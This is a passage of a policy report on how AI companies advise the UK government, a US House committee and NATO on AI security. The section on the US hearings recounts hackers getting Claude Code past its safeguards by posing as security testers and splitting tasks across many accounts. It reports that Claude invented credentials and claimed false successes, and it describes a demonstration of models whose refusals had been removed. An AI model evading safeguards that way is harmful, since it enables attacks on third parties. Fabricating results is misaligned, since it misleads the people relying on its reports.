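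Officials also used the study to justify acting at all. They argued that security requirements were "seen as essential" because industry and governments kept making the same recommendations. But Garraghan had attributed the overlap partly to the frameworks borrowing from each other, which makes it weaker evidence of independent agreement. DSIT quoted his conclusion that the risks justified new recommendations but left this caveat out of its summary, an omission that is more DSIT's fault than the company's.

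The consultation ran until 9 August 2024 and drew 123 responses, about two-thirds from organisations, according to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025). Of those who answered the question, 80% supported DSIT's plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and at least 83% supported each principle. Some respondents wanted the requirements to be compulsory immediately, but DSIT declined, citing the support for its plan.

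The replies still changed the text a good deal:

- DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on disposing safely of models and data at the end of their life.
- It replaced the term "data controllers", which already has a meaning in data protection law, with "data custodians".
- It rewrote the principle on user interactions so that it centres on human responsibility, after some respondents had misread it and others had found it too burdensome.
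- It rejected requests for rules on ethics, bias and safety, because the code was about security only.
- It paid for an implementation guide, since many respondents wanted more detail and DSIT did not want to put it in the code itself.

The change that mattered most to testing companies was in the ninth principle. The draft had said that evaluations should involve red teaming or similar attacks, and that independent outsiders should carry them out where possible. Some respondents found this too prescriptive and pointed out that no agreed international framework for red teaming existed. In DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January, that principle no longer mentions red teaming. It says developers and operators "should use independent security testers" with relevant skills, and omits the qualifier "where possible".

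The code is voluntary, and it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Testing a system before deployment is a requirement, but hiring an independent tester is a recommendation. The code therefore officially recommends the services of companies such as Mindgard and NCC Group without obliging anyone to buy them.

Organisations that follow the code must keep a full inventory of their AI assets, and developers must publish fingerprints of the model components they share. Developers must also record where public training data came from so that they can later trace poisoned data, such as a bank's doctored merchant list.

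DSIT was open about the benefit to vendors, saying in the consultation that a code and standard would let cyber security companies and certification firms help others test and assure their products. When respondents worried about a skills shortage, DSIT studied the British market and found that a significant number of firms already offered services that matched the code. It also chose a third company, Kainos, which builds AI systems for clients, to write the implementation guide. DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each version. In its announcement, Kainos credited the work to its experience of writing standards and deploying AI, and invited public-sector readers to download a report on AI.

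### A witness and an author

A witness has little control over what a committee does with the evidence. Anley had perhaps an hour in front of peers who also heard from developers, academics and rival vendors. They could ask him about his company's interests, just as MPs could when they questioned AI companies in October 2026 about the companies' own incidents. NCC Group could influence the committee only by persuading it, and others were making most of the same points.

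A commissioned author has more control because the client asks only one person. Garraghan decided which papers counted, how to group them and how to describe each measure. Officials then worked from his list, and few readers were likely to go back to the 67 sources. If he had exaggerated the case for red teaming, it would have been harder to spot than a self-serving answer at a hearing, but he doesn't seem to have done so.

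But Mindgard's framing had limited influence. Mindgard listed security measures, while DSIT chose between a voluntary code, a certification scheme and regulation. The department also had other evidence, including a survey of 350 businesses and a review of the research literature by Queen's University Belfast. Without Mindgard, the code would probably have had much the same principles, with different references. It is less clear whether officials would have had as neat a case for acting.

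The two routes also differ in what the public can check. The study's title page shows that its author ran Mindgard, and anyone can read and criticise its method. The Lords published transcripts with names. The consultation in between was the most opaque stage, because DSIT promised to treat responses confidentially, let people answer anonymously and published only themes and percentages. Nobody outside the department can tell which companies objected to the red-teaming clause, or whether any testing company asked to keep independent testers in.

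Both companies used their advice as advertising. NCC Group claimed that the government had adopted its advice, although policy matched it only in part. Mindgard says on its website that the government commissioned it to carry out the study, and offers the research for download. Mindgard's description is accurate and probably better for business than NCC Group's claim.

### The European standard

DSIT always intended the code to be a first draft of an international standard. It took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body in which companies have a large role, because ETSI usually works quickly and its standards are free. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. The specification kept the thirteen principles and divided them into 72 items that an organisation can track, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes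 principles for cyber security of AI*.

A full European Standard, EN 304 223, followed in December 2025. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) highlighted data poisoning and hidden instructions among the threats that ordinary software security had not had to deal with. techUK, the British technology trade body, traced the standard back to the NCSC and CISA guidelines and the UK code in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. European Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

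The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* warned that organisations can comply fully with standards and still have poor security, especially when compliance and security share a budget. This concern is credible because Garraghan had found so little evidence about which measures work against real attacks. A company could therefore satisfy all 72 items without anyone knowing how much safer it had become.

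In June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government had contributed to ETSI's implementation guide and was now working on a conformity assessment, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A conformity assessment sets out how to check whether a system meets a standard, so this document could settle what a validator has to do and may matter most to the testing companies. NCC Group had asked the Lords for compulsory outside validation in 2023, but the government has not said that anyone must hire a validator.

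## Anthropic and OpenAI before the House Homeland Security Committee, 2025 to 2026

A subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee heard from Swanson in 2023, and two years later the committee turned to the frontier developers. Andrew Garbarino, who had questioned Swanson, now chaired the full committee, and Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chaired its cybersecurity subcommittee. Between December 2025 and June 2026 they held public hearings and private meetings on much the same subjects, so the two can be compared directly.

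| Date | Session | Who spoke | How outsiders know about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Public hearing | Anthropic, Google, Quantum XChange, Seven Hill Ventures | Printed record, written statements and later written answers |
| March 2026 | Private roundtable | Jack Clark of Anthropic | Little is public beyond the meeting itself |
| 22 April 2026 | Closed demonstration | Researchers from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Members talked to reporters, who also received research material |
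| 23 April 2026 | Two staff briefings, reported as classified | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | A committee aide and short company statements |
| 13 May 2026 | Closed briefing with a live demonstration of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | A committee aide and one other unnamed attendee |
| 4 June 2026 | Public hearing | Google, the Frontier Model Forum, Corridor, the Electronic Frontier Foundation | Video, transcript and written statements |

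### The espionage campaign

Two subcommittees jointly held the December hearing, which covered AI, quantum computing and cloud services. Four witnesses testified under oath, none of them from OpenAI, according to the printed record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Logan Graham runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Royal Hansen is a Google vice-president in charge of security engineering. Eddy Zervigon heads Quantum XChange, which sells encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and Michael Coates founded Seven Hill Ventures, which invests in cybersecurity start-ups.

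The members mostly wanted to hear about a spying campaign that Anthropic had reported the month before. Graham testified that in mid-September 2025 Anthropic had caught hackers using its model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored them. The hackers had not broken into Anthropic. They had built a framework around Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run programs, and it worked in stages:

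1. A human operator named a target, and Claude surveyed several targets' systems at once.
2. Claude used ordinary security tools, many of them open source, to look for weak points.
3. Claude tried to exploit those weak points. Where it succeeded, it moved further into the network and searched for valuable information.
4. Claude sorted what it had found by intelligence value and wrote a report for the operators.

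To get past the safeguards, the hackers told Claude they were carrying out legitimate security tests. They also divided the work among many accounts, so each task looked harmless by itself, and hid where their traffic came from. Anthropic noticed within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and spent the next ten days banning accounts, warning the targets and working with the authorities.

Graham estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, roughly what a ten-person team would do under one manager. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number. He said Claude invented credentials and claimed successes it had not had, so the operators had to check its results. It also needed a human's approval before it moved from surveying a network to attacking it, and it used only techniques that security specialists already knew.

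All of this came from Anthropic's own investigation. The company based its view of who sponsored the hackers on their technical infrastructure, choice of targets and working hours, which included lunch breaks and excluded Chinese public holidays. Members could not check that evidence during the hearing, and Coates relied on Anthropic's published report when he discussed the campaign. Still, a company gains little by inventing an abuse of its own product, so the core of the account is credible. The estimate of scale deserves more caution, because Anthropic benefits if people believe its model can do the work of ten people.

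Some members went further than Graham. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the campaign China's first AI-powered cyber attack "against our country", whereas Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well have been American, and Coates said the targets were across the United States, but Graham neither confirmed nor corrected Magaziner's description.

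### What Anthropic asked for

Graham asked for government testing of models before release and a permanent legal basis for CAISI, the federal testing centre. He wanted better channels for developers and government to share information about threats, and he urged the industry to give network defenders access to capable models. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China. In written answers after the hearing, Anthropic called the export controls the most important structural safeguard available.

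All of these have good security arguments behind them, and most also suited Anthropic. The company had already supplied its models to many of the largest cybersecurity firms, so more use by defenders meant more sales. Graham said that CAISI's tests let Anthropic launch its models faster and with more confidence. Export controls would hold back Chinese competitors. Sharing threat information has the least obvious commercial value, since Anthropic would be giving away what it had learned.

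Graham based his case for the chip controls on the espionage campaign. He argued that the hackers had used an American model because American policy had kept China short of the computing power needed to train an equally good one. Their use of an American model, he said, let Anthropic detect and stop them. He argued that with enough chips, Chinese laboratories could build models as capable as Claude but without its safeguards, and American companies would not see the attacks coming.

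The argument is serious, but Google's evidence to the committee six months later weakened it a little. Joyce (2026) wrote in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* that attackers were already finding software flaws with less advanced models by building specialised software around them. Chip controls may therefore delay the most capable attacks without keeping useful AI away from attackers.

The Democrats already agreed with Graham. Before any witness spoke, Shri Thanedar of Michigan had attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Magaziner then invited anyone present to defend the sale, and nobody did. Neither Nvidia nor the administration had a witness there, so the committee heard only one side. Ogles, a Republican, said that deciding which chips to share was probably not a conversation for a public setting.

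When Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what DHS and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, should do first if money was short, the witnesses mostly named priorities close to their own businesses. Graham wanted channels for sharing threat information and a list of the infrastructure to protect. Hansen, whose company sells cloud services, chose modernisation. Zervigon wanted to protect the network connections that carry the most important data, which is what his company does. Coates chose information sharing and autonomous defence systems, a natural market for the start-ups he invests in. All four may have been right, but Strong had no witness without a commercial interest to help him judge their advice.

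Coates also returned to Swanson's idea from two years earlier that the bill of materials in software contracts should list any AI models in the product and where they came from. As a new reason, he cited a report by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned Tibet or other subjects the Chinese government dislikes. He acknowledged that this might be an accidental result of the training data.

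Hansen, like Swanson, made a stronger claim aloud than in writing. In his written statement, he said that adversaries were "experimenting with" malicious software that uses AI during live operations, but at the hearing he said they were "deploying" it. The version the committee first put online, *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (Hansen, 2025), also contains a stray drafting note, beginning "could we say something like", that is missing from the printed record. These small details show that company testimony can be the work of several people and that the official record can differ from what the witness submitted.

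Some questions went unanswered even in public. Magaziner asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards in commercial AI. Hansen described Google's voluntary security framework, and then Magaziner's time ran out. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the other subcommittee, asked which part of DHS had been working with Anthropic so that he could thank it. Graham could not say and offered to follow up. Strong asked what CISA and DHS could see when someone misused an AI tool, and Graham did not know. This left a large gap, since the committee oversees DHS and the hearing was partly about how well the department learns of such attacks.

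Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, objected in writing to DHS's own use of AI for surveillance, including a $9.2 million contract with the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and asked for limits on what the government may do with the technology. None of the witnesses discussed the subject.

Ogles ended the hearing by inviting the witnesses to bring problems directly to him. He proposed a working group that would report to the committee, said each witness would have access to Congress every day of the week, and promised to answer his phone. Such access, which leaves no transcript when it happens by phone, is probably more useful to a company than five minutes of testimony.

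### Roundtables and a demonstration without safeguards

By then Garbarino was holding private roundtables with technology executives, according to a Washington Post report that Axios repeated in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who warned the Security Council about corporate power in 2023, took part in one in March 2026. Outsiders cannot tell what he asked for or whether anyone disagreed with him.

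At the next closed session, on 22 April 2026, researchers from a DHS centre on terrorism and technology showed House members American and foreign models whose refusals had been removed. They hid the models' names and let members type their own questions. In research that the centre gave to reporters, an ordinary model refused to help plan an attack on a public event, but an altered model complied. Garbarino said afterwards that one model had told him in under three seconds how to kidnap a member of Congress, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico article that the committee reposted.

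More is known about this session than about any of the companies' private ones, because the researchers handed out material and several members spoke under their own names. The researchers also had no model to sell. But the members described how quickly and willingly the models answered, not whether the instructions would have worked. The article also overstated Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, calling it the first documented "fully automated" cyberattack, although Anthropic estimated that people had done 10 to 20% of the work.

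Six days later HiddenLayer published the article, discussed earlier, that used the demonstration to promote its security platform. Bluhm usefully corrected the committee and the press, which had called the models "jailbroken". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an intact model to ignore its safeguards. It works only some of the time, and developers can often block it later. The members had seen permanently altered models, and no later instruction reliably restores what has been removed.

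This correction weakens HiddenLayer's sales argument. Bluhm had already conceded that the company's scanner would not deal with such a change, and the other measures he recommended help businesses that might install a tampered model by mistake. The members were worried about people who get an altered model on purpose, and those people will not buy monitoring software. The demonstration gave Congress a reason to worry about altered models in general, but it was weak evidence for HiddenLayer's products.

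### The staff briefings of April

That Thursday, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the committee's staff in separate sessions. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings were classified. The company statements Axios quoted did not include that word. The aide said the briefings covered the companies' newest models, what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". The copying method, called *distillation*, is to train one model on a stronger model's answers.

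Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. Both companies were also working to give federal agencies access. Committee staff were therefore hearing about the danger of these models from companies that wanted the government to use them, and about distillation from companies whose prices it threatened. That doesn't make the briefings misleading, and the staff had few other sources on the new models.

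OpenAI said it had briefed several Senate and House committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic described its session as part of a regular series for congressional staff. Neither company said what it had asked for, if anything, and Axios did not name anyone who spoke.

### Anthropic demonstrates Mythos

On 13 May Anthropic showed Mythos to members of the committee behind closed doors. Logan Graham led the briefing with Josh Tilstra of the company's national security policy team, according to The Hill, as cited in CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. A committee aide said the demonstration was live and let members watch the model find and reason about software flaws.

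Several of the lawmakers with most responsibility for the subject were absent. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's senior Democrat, and Ogles both told CyberScoop that they had been unable to attend. Delia Ramirez, by then the senior Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee, was also unable to attend, and her office said that staff would tell her what had happened. CyberScoop reported that committee Democrats had asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, but did not report an answer.

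Almost everything known about the discussion comes from the aide and one other attendee, neither of whom CyberScoop named. The points they reported closely fit Anthropic's interests, but members also had their own reasons to care about each one.

| What the attendees reported | What Anthropic stood to gain | Why members might have cared anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, including civilian cyber defenders, urgently need access to the best American models. | Government users for Mythos | The committee oversees CISA, which reportedly lacked Mythos while the National Security Agency had it. |
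| Members of both parties wanted to keep America's advantage in computing power. | Support for the chip controls it had requested in December | Democrats had been attacking chip sales to China since before Graham testified. |
| Members asked how the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label was affecting the use of Mythos. | Sympathy in its dispute with the Pentagon, which had applied the label | The Pentagon said that it was using Mythos despite the label. |
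| China might copy, steal or quickly commoditise American models. | Protection against cheaper rivals | The White House had made a similar accusation in April. |

Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell whether Graham led the members to these conclusions or they already held them. The aide's remarks and the second attendee's recollections leave out what software Mythos examined, whether anyone asked about its mistakes, how many members came, and whether Anthropic repeated its December requests. Companies usually choose the task for a live demonstration, so the members probably watched something Anthropic expected to go well.

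The DHS session three weeks earlier had pushed members in another direction. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, said afterward that powerful models needed guardrails, and Axios reported that members felt a new urgency about regulation. After the Mythos demonstration, the aide said it was urgent to get such models into federal agencies. A person could sensibly want both, but legislators who attended only one session would have had quite different ideas of what Congress needed to do first, depending on which one they saw.

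### The public hearing of 4 June

Ogles had told CyberScoop that he planned a subcommittee hearing related to Mythos. No one from Anthropic or OpenAI testified at the hearing he held three weeks later, but both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose executive director, Chris Meserole, did testify. Google, also a member, had its own witness, Sandra Joyce, who runs its threat intelligence group. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, spoke for Corridor, which sells security software for AI-written code. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, was the only witness without industry backing.

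Ogles opened with much of what the companies had been telling Congress. He warned of a Chinese hacker armed with a model that finds flaws faster than any human team, and of foreign copies of American models that lack the originals' safeguards, according to the transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He said that the most advanced model "was judged too dangerous to release publicly" and had gone to about 50 large companies instead, but he did not say that Anthropic had both made the model and judged it too dangerous.

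Meserole said he had not come to advocate particular policies. He also said the latest models' hacking abilities matched forecasts from more than a year earlier and should not have surprised anyone. This was his most useful point, though it probably helped his organization's members less than alarm would have. In December, Graham had spoken of an "inflection point". The two views are compatible, since a steady trend can still cross an important threshold, but Meserole's gives legislators less reason to treat one company's model as a special event.

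He then came close to advocacy, telling the subcommittee that any serious effort to protect American infrastructure had to deal with hostile distillation. He also asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls so that companies could share information more easily. Later he said that foreign models used to take 12 to 18 months to match American ones and now took four to six, and that he didn't think distillation was unrelated. Distillation may have contributed, but faster progress in China would also shorten the gap. His members would gain commercially from action against distillation whatever the cause.

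Cable gave another explanation for the spread of Chinese models. He said American companies used them because they performed best among the models that anyone may download and adapt, and no American developer offered an equivalent at the frontier. He proposed encouraging open American models with safeguards. This would give companies like Corridor, which builds on other firms' models, more choice, but it would also create more competition for developers that sell access to closed models. The closed briefings, each with one developer, were unlikely to reveal this conflict of interests within the industry.

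He also pointed out that Anthropic had used Mythos to report about 1,500 flaws to the people responsible for the software, and only 6% had been fixed, which a demonstration of the model might not show. Finding flaws was no longer the hard part, and many of those Mythos found were of kinds known for decades. He concluded that software makers should prevent whole classes of flaw from the start. Corridor sells help with this, and his claim that the right guidance cuts flaws in AI-written code by 60% came from its own customers.

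Joyce and Cable both favoured federal money for poorly protected local services. Joyce asked for cybersecurity grants, and Cable backed the PILLAR Act, a bill to fund state and local defences. Small water utilities need the help, though some of the money would also go to companies such as theirs.

The majority on the House Committee on Homeland Security published its own summary, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), the next day. It quotes Joyce, Meserole and Cable at length but only lists Guariglia as a witness. His testimony is available in the transcript and the video, but there is no such record of any dissent there may have been in May.

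### What followed

In April Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, opened a joint investigation into the security risks of using Chinese AI models. The investigation suits Anthropic and OpenAI, whose products compete with those models, but nothing public shows that either company asked for it. Coates had already told the Homeland Security Committee in December that American software was coming to depend on DeepSeek, and Ogles had been warning about China since the start of that hearing. The Homeland Security Committee's June summary mentioned the investigation's launch but reported no findings.

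The most important legislation came from outside the committee. On 4 June, the day of the hearing, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. This is the closest match to anything Graham had requested, but Anthropic was supporting an idea that already had a sponsor. A House task force that Obernolte co-led had recommended a similar step in the previous Congress, and Obernolte announced his plan to legislate in January 2026.

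The draft bill would also require developers of the most capable models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and undergo independent audits, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Graham had asked for published safety practices in December, but his written statement called for "light-touch" rules and did not mention outside auditors. The draft would also renew the 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Hansen and Coates had supported renewing it, but only after they were asked by Thanedar, who had already called for a ten-year extension in his opening statement.

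For three years, the draft would override state laws on how developers build models, but states could still regulate how people use them. Labour unions and some advocacy groups objected to the override. Graham had not asked for one in December. Coates had complained about a patchwork of state rules when LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about the risks of leaving AI unregulated.

Garbarino's private meetings may have influenced the draft. Axios reported in April that he had been discussing his roundtables with Obernolte, so what Clark or another executive said there could have reached the person writing the bill. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because there is no record of the roundtables to compare with the text. The legislation also left Garbarino's committee with little control over the main provisions. Lawmakers divided the draft into separate bills, and the House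 Science Committee passed eleven of them in July. The safety rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

None of these bills had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December.

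## NATO: companies as advisers and suppliers

NATO, the military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America, often gets both advice and products from the same company. Congressional committees also take advice from AI companies but seldom buy anything from them. NATO cannot pass laws, so companies that approach it usually want contracts, a say in its technical standards, or the attention of its member governments.

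### Which parts of NATO take advice

NATO's member governments make its main decisions by consensus in the North Atlantic Council, where each has one representative. Companies mostly deal with other NATO bodies, whose powers vary widely.

| Body | How companies reach it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff in Brussels, including Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, Assistant Secretary General for Cyber and Digital Transformation | Partnerships, conferences, workshops and joint exercises | It drafts policy for the governments to approve. |
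| NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) | Tenders, trials and industry events | It buys and runs NATO's networks and cyber defences, with money the governments provide. |
| Data and AI Review Board | Work on a certification standard for AI | Its national experts advise on how to put NATO's principles for AI into practice. |
| Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, Tallinn | Support for its conference and exercises | It chooses its own research and training, but makes no policy or purchases for NATO. |
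| NATO Industrial Advisory Group | Membership | It makes no decisions, and advises the national officials in charge of arms purchases. |
| NATO Parliamentary Assembly | Site visits, meetings and invitations to speak | Its members, who sit in national parliaments, pass resolutions that governments may ignore. |

Companies selling to NATO have most to gain from NCIA. The agency presented an indicative forecast of about €2.7 billion in needs from industry at the NATO Edge 26 technology conference in İzmir, Turkey, in November 2026, according to Italpress' *La Nato rafforzerà la cooperazione con l'industria per una difesa cyber strategica*. The forecast covered networks, communications and information services as well as cyber defence, and Italpress did not report how much of it was for AI.

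Ellermann-Kingombe has said that NATO's annual spending on cyber defence rose from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*.

In its first AI strategy, from 2021, NATO promised regular high-level talks with technology companies so that it could learn about AI and help shape its development. In the revised strategy of 2024, it planned a network of companies, universities and non-profit groups, with particular attention to firms that had not traditionally supplied armed forces. Frontier AI developers and young AI security vendors fit that description.

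Ellermann-Kingombe gave a more practical reason in an October 2026 interview for Digi24's *Atacuri cibernetice, dezinformare și cabluri sabotate*. Private operators own much of the infrastructure that NATO's defence plans rely on, such as communications and energy cables, and they collect the sensor data that would show an attack under way. NATO wants that data, and in return it tries to share as much intelligence as it can with industry. Both sides need this exchange, but it also gives participating companies information their competitors may lack.

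### Workshops, partnerships and the Ankara summit

The smallest documented contact is a workshop on AI security that Blue41, a company that helps customers secure AI agents, held at NATO headquarters on 27 January. Blue41's short note about the visit does not give the year or the participants' names. On the same page, the company offers to find where untrusted data reaches a customer's agents, the weakness behind prompt injection, and invites readers to book an introduction. The workshop may have been very useful to NATO's staff, but the public account of it is also an advertisement.

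In May 2026 NATO announced partnerships with Microsoft, the Slovak security company ESET, and Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Protect AI ten months earlier. NATO called the partnerships "strategic" and "non-commercial", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO deepens cyber defence effort amid threats to critical infrastructure* (2026). They cover dialogue, information sharing, exchanges of good practice and joint activities. NATO said the partnerships followed from its leaders' decision in Vilnius in 2023 to work more closely with private cyber companies.

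These agreements may not involve a sale, but a vendor that talks regularly with NATO's cyber staff will learn what worries them and what they may soon need. The Brussels Times mentioned no restriction on the three companies bidding for NATO contracts.

NATO announced the partnerships at CyCon, the Tallinn centre's annual conference. Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks were also partners of the conference, along with Cloudflare, Siemens, CrowdStrike and the Estonian firm CybExer, according to Arvutimaailm's *Tallinnas alanud CyCon 2026 otsib tehisarust digitaalset kaitsekilpi* (2026). Some of these companies were helping to pay for or host the event. In his opening speech, Ellermann-Kingombe urged the audience to treat AI as a strategic advantage as well as a threat, and he wanted closer cooperation with the private sector.

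Earlier that month in Warsaw, he had argued for speed because new AI tools could cut the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack on it from weeks to hours. Defenders might then have only minutes to repair the flaw, he said, according to Digi24's *NATO avertizează că IA reduce drastic termenele de reacție*. NATO is building an integrated cyber centre where allies and company representatives will work together.

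Ellermann-Kingombe's concern is well founded, and companies use the same argument to sell AI for cyber defence. But faster detection solves only part of the problem because repairs lag far behind, as Jack Cable told Congress a few weeks later.

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026. The official programme was to include a defence industry forum for the first time at a NATO summit, according to *NATO parliamentary delegation visits Turkish drone giant Baykar* (Akan and Avcioglu, 2026). At the 2025 summit in The Hague, Silicon Valley's defence companies were already treated as "a new kind of royalty", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Wary of Washington, Europe frets it will be left behind*.

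A week before the Ankara summit, the speakers of allied parliaments toured Baykar, a Turkish maker of combat drones. Its chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, led the tour, and the visitors heard about the company's projects.

Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and AI software to armed forces, gave NATO written advice the same month. Scale AI (2026) warned that Europe risked rearming for an outdated kind of war. It argued that the decisive question was how fast the alliance could "sense, decide, and act", and recommended AI agents, which the company sells. Two Scale AI executives responsible for public-sector and defence business signed the paper, so its commercial purpose was easy to see.

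The annual Cyber Defence Conference brought allied governments and cyber companies to NATO headquarters on 18 November. Ellermann-Kingombe told them they needed to rehearse together for a real crisis, including how they would set priorities, share information and keep services running, according to The Brussels Times (2026). He also wanted them to practise using AI securely and coping with disruptions to it. The Brussels Times based its article on NATO's own account and named no company and reported no request from one.

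Radmila Shekerinska, NATO's deputy secretary general, had told companies at NATO Edge the day before that they were "not just service providers" but strategic partners, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO urges defence tech firms to act as 'partners' in global security*. That may fairly describe how much NATO needs them, but buyers normally keep more distance from service providers than from partners, and officials have to remember that a partner recommending a purchase is also a seller.

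### OpenAI's work with NCIA

In March 2026, OpenAI was considering a contract to put its AI on NATO's unclassified networks, according to an unnamed source cited in domain-b's *OpenAI weighing contract to deploy AI on NATO networks, source says*. NATO did not confirm this. OpenAI had just agreed to deploy its technology on a classified Pentagon network and then published an assurance that nobody would intentionally use its systems for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", according to DZRH's *OpenAI looking at contract with NATO, source says*. That wording does not cover most people in other NATO countries.

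On 17 November, during NATO Edge, OpenAI announced that it was working with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models. The access comes through Daybreak, a programme that lets defenders vetted by OpenAI use the models to review code, investigate suspicious activity, and develop and test fixes. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* does not give a price or mention the talks reported in March, so NATO might be paying under a contract or using the models in some cheaper or trial arrangement.

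The announcement included one figure for NATO's use, which had reached as many as 300 billion tokens a month. A *token* is the unit of text a language model processes. In English it averages about three-quarters of a word, so 300 billion tokens would be about 225 billion words.

NATO's staff have not written or read anything like that much. An AI agent works in steps, and the model typically processes its earlier material again at each step. An agent that checks a fairly small program of 100,000 tokens in 50 steps, rereading all of it each time, uses 5 million input tokens, and 60,000 such checks in a month would use 300 billion. OpenAI called its count "raw", which suggests that it includes this repetition.

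"Up to" also means that 300 billion was the peak, and OpenAI did not give an average. The figure shows that NATO is using the models heavily in at least some months, but not how many flaws the models found, how many false alarms staff had to investigate, or whether NATO's networks are safer.

OpenAI had better evidence from elsewhere in Europe. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the software makers have published fixes for all four. ENISA also reviewed 27 software projects with CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber emergency team, using models from several developers. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

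That false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to all the models in the review, so OpenAI cannot claim it for its own models. It also covers only the possible flaws that maintainers assessed and does not measure how many flaws the models missed.

Poland's cyber emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. The team's researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. After MikroTik released fixes, they confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks they had seen. No comparable result is public for NATO, perhaps because it does not want to reveal weaknesses in its own networks.

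### Training the staff and shaping the comparison

OpenAI also supported the 2026 edition of Crossed Swords, an exercise in which the Tallinn centre trains specialists for offensive cyber operations. In a new part of the training, participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents. They worked alongside the agents as operators, and the organisers stressed human oversight.

The participants will presumably return to their own organisations knowing OpenAI's tools better than other companies' tools, and some may later advise on what to buy. Any influence on later purchases may be unintended, since a trainer has to teach with some product, but it would be smaller if the exercise used products from several companies.

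Dylan Browne, general manager of the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), said that as the agency expanded its use of AI it would learn more about token consumption, patterns of use and costs, which would help it "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions", according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). NCIA's use of OpenAI's models is therefore producing at least some of the data it will use to judge OpenAI's competitors.

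Browne's plan has a sensible side. A buyer that knows its own needs and costs depends less on what salespeople tell it, and his mention of competing products suggests that NCIA has not settled on OpenAI. But the data can mislead if NCIA compares the wrong things. Take two invented models that both look for flaws in NATO's software:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used in one review | 5 million | 8 million |
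| Price per million tokens | €2.00 | €1.50 |
| Cost of one review | €10 | €12 |
| Reviews needed to find one real flaw | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of each real flaw found | €200 | €120 |

Model A uses fewer tokens and costs less per review, but Model B costs 40% less per real flaw found. An agency that has used only Model A will know the first three figures in that model's column well but have no reliable figures for Model B. Token counts are also hard to compare between companies, because each developer's models divide text into tokens differently.

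Discounts could distort the comparison further. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services around the world (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). OpenAI has not said whether NATO benefits. If it does, costs recorded during the discount will be lower than what NATO would pay later, when its staff are used to the tools and switching is harder.

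NCIA could avoid most of these problems by giving several companies' models the same tasks and letting people with no stake in the result confirm the flaws. ENISA and CERT-EU did something similar when they used several models and let the software's maintainers decide which flaws were real. Browne has not said how NCIA will make its comparison.

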